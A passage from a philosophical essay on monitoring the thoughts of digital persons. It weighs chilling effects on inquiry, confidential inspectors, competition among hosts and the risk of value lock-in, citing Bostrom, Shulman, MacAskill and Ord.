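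Finally, other people would hear fewer unfamiliar arguments. If Ruth keeps quiet about deletion, nobody can learn from her if she is right or show why if she is wrong. Human beings differ in caution, so when one writer keeps quiet, another may speak. But ten thousand copies of Ruth would all remember the penalty that made her cautious and might all avoid the same subject, so a society could have a large population but very few independent thinkers.

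The evidence for these losses is uneven. The surveillance studies modestly support the idea that Ruth would avoid the question or keep quiet about it. The prediction that she would caricature the view relies on evidence from language models, whose behaviour comes from training and may have nothing to do with fear. Nobody has been able to read people's thoughts, so no study has measured whether being monitored in this way makes people abandon a line of thought halfway.

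### Calm monitors and forgetful inspectors

A machine need not feel the outrage that people felt at Robert. A monitor could ignore how long Ruth thinks about deletion and how much sympathy she has for it. It could also treat the same argument the same way whoever thought of it, which most human communities fail to do. This would remove one source of unfairness. But somebody still has to decide what the monitor flags and what happens to the people it flags, and they could make those decisions out of outrage. Losing computing time would also give Ruth the same reason to stop thinking about deletion whether or not the machine that cut it felt any outrage.

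Digital persons might also lack any sense of taint. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that many moral intuitions rely on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. Ruth would probably inherit her feelings from the human whose brain was copied to make her, but an AI with a different design might think about anything without discomfort. The direct evidence that people feel tainted by their thoughts is weak anyway, so this difference may not matter much. An untroubled AI could still avoid a subject because it would lose computing time when flagged. If it cared only about its computing time, it might avoid the subject more consistently than a curious or stubborn human would.

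The best reply is that monitoring could be confidential. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that would have full access to a computer, report whether any crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be open so that everyone could verify how it worked. Ruth would have to trust the inspector with everything, but others would learn from it only whether she had committed a crime.

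Such an inspector might encourage exploration. At present, a philosopher who writes sympathetically about killing cannot prove that she isn't planning to kill anyone. If Ruth's neighbours knew that a reliable inspector had found no intended victim and no plan, they would have less reason to fear her, and she could follow her argument to its conclusion. People tell doctors and priests things they tell nobody else, partly because they expect confidentiality.

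The arrangement would have to meet several conditions, however. The inspector would have to make very few mistakes, or it would send the police 1,000 names for every real planner. Ruth would also need a way to contest a false report, which is difficult if the only witness has erased its memory. She might keep a sealed record of the inspection that only she could open. The computers would have to be secure, because a thief who copied the inspector's memory before it was erased would have Ruth's entire mind. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that openness would make brain emulation safer if people can keep the computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable.

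She would also have to believe the assurance. PRISM had been running for years before most people heard of it, and a digital person could not easily rule out another undisclosed monitor. Gizmodo, reporting Sandberg's views, lists a lack of privacy among the dangers for emulations, along with copying, editing and instant erasure. Someone able to edit her could make her feel reassured even if the assurance were false.

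Chomanski examines this kind of power through a story in which a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo turned into a healthy child. The genie will also implant a device that can change the child's personality or kill it, and only Balthasar will control it. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world, including him, can always be relied on to act justly, but not if people there enjoy making others suffer. Whether it is right to create someone so vulnerable depends on what others will do with their power.

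Real people fall between these extremes, so Chomanski turns to institutions and concludes that competing ones would protect emulations better than a single central authority. Ruth, for example, might be able to move to another host if hers flagged philosophers too freely. But someone who wanted to torture simulated prisoners would also look for a lenient host. A sensible compromise might require every host to check for victims and serious plans, and leave everything else to competition. That would let philosophers leave a strict host without letting torturers avoid those checks by moving.

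### If a society fixes its values

Human taboos have often weakened because the people who enforced them died and their successors cared less. This might not happen in a digital society. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill uses the term value lock-in for an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. Bostrom and Shulman explain how AI could make institutions that stable. A society could entrust its laws to minds committed to enforcing them, and copy those minds exactly. Such minds might protect minority rights or keep a tyranny in power for millions of years.

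Exact copies of a committed enforcer would not lose interest over time. If they also monitored thought, they could find people who had not yet told anyone about their doubts. Bentham could not safely publish his essay on sex between men, but he could write it, and the manuscript survived until opinion had changed. Under thought monitoring, a digital Bentham might lose the idea before he could finish writing it down.

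Evan Williams's argument that every society probably commits some grave wrong without noticing makes this prospect worse, because a society that made its values permanent would make its mistakes permanent too. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), counts some outcomes of this kind as existential catastrophes, which permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. One of his examples is a world that never recognises some serious form of harm and so continues it, though its inhabitants might be quite content.

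In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that early decisions about the welfare of digital beings could have lasting effects, and mention that people might train AI systems to prefer servitude, to reject the idea of digital rights or to deny that they are sentient, whatever the truth. Harriet McBryde Johnson could answer Peter Singer from her own experience of disability, but a digital person trained in this way could not give that kind of testimony. If a monitor also penalised everyone who wondered whether digital servitude was wrong, the practice might never face a serious objection.

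Refusing to monitor anyone could end moral inquiry just as permanently if a digital person secretly planned a pandemic that killed everyone. Ord's definition covers both extinction and a permanent bad society, so anyone who accepts it has to compare the two risks, though nobody can do that with much confidence for minds that do not yet exist.

Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. A society that followed this advice might monitor thought only under laws that lapse unless legislators renew them. It might also require the monitor to ignore any thought about whether monitoring is wrong, however hostile. The risk would be small, since a digital person who wants to abolish the monitor by argument is not planning violence, any more than Ruth is. If the monitoring turned out to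 be a mistake, the people who had been free to think so could explain why it should end.
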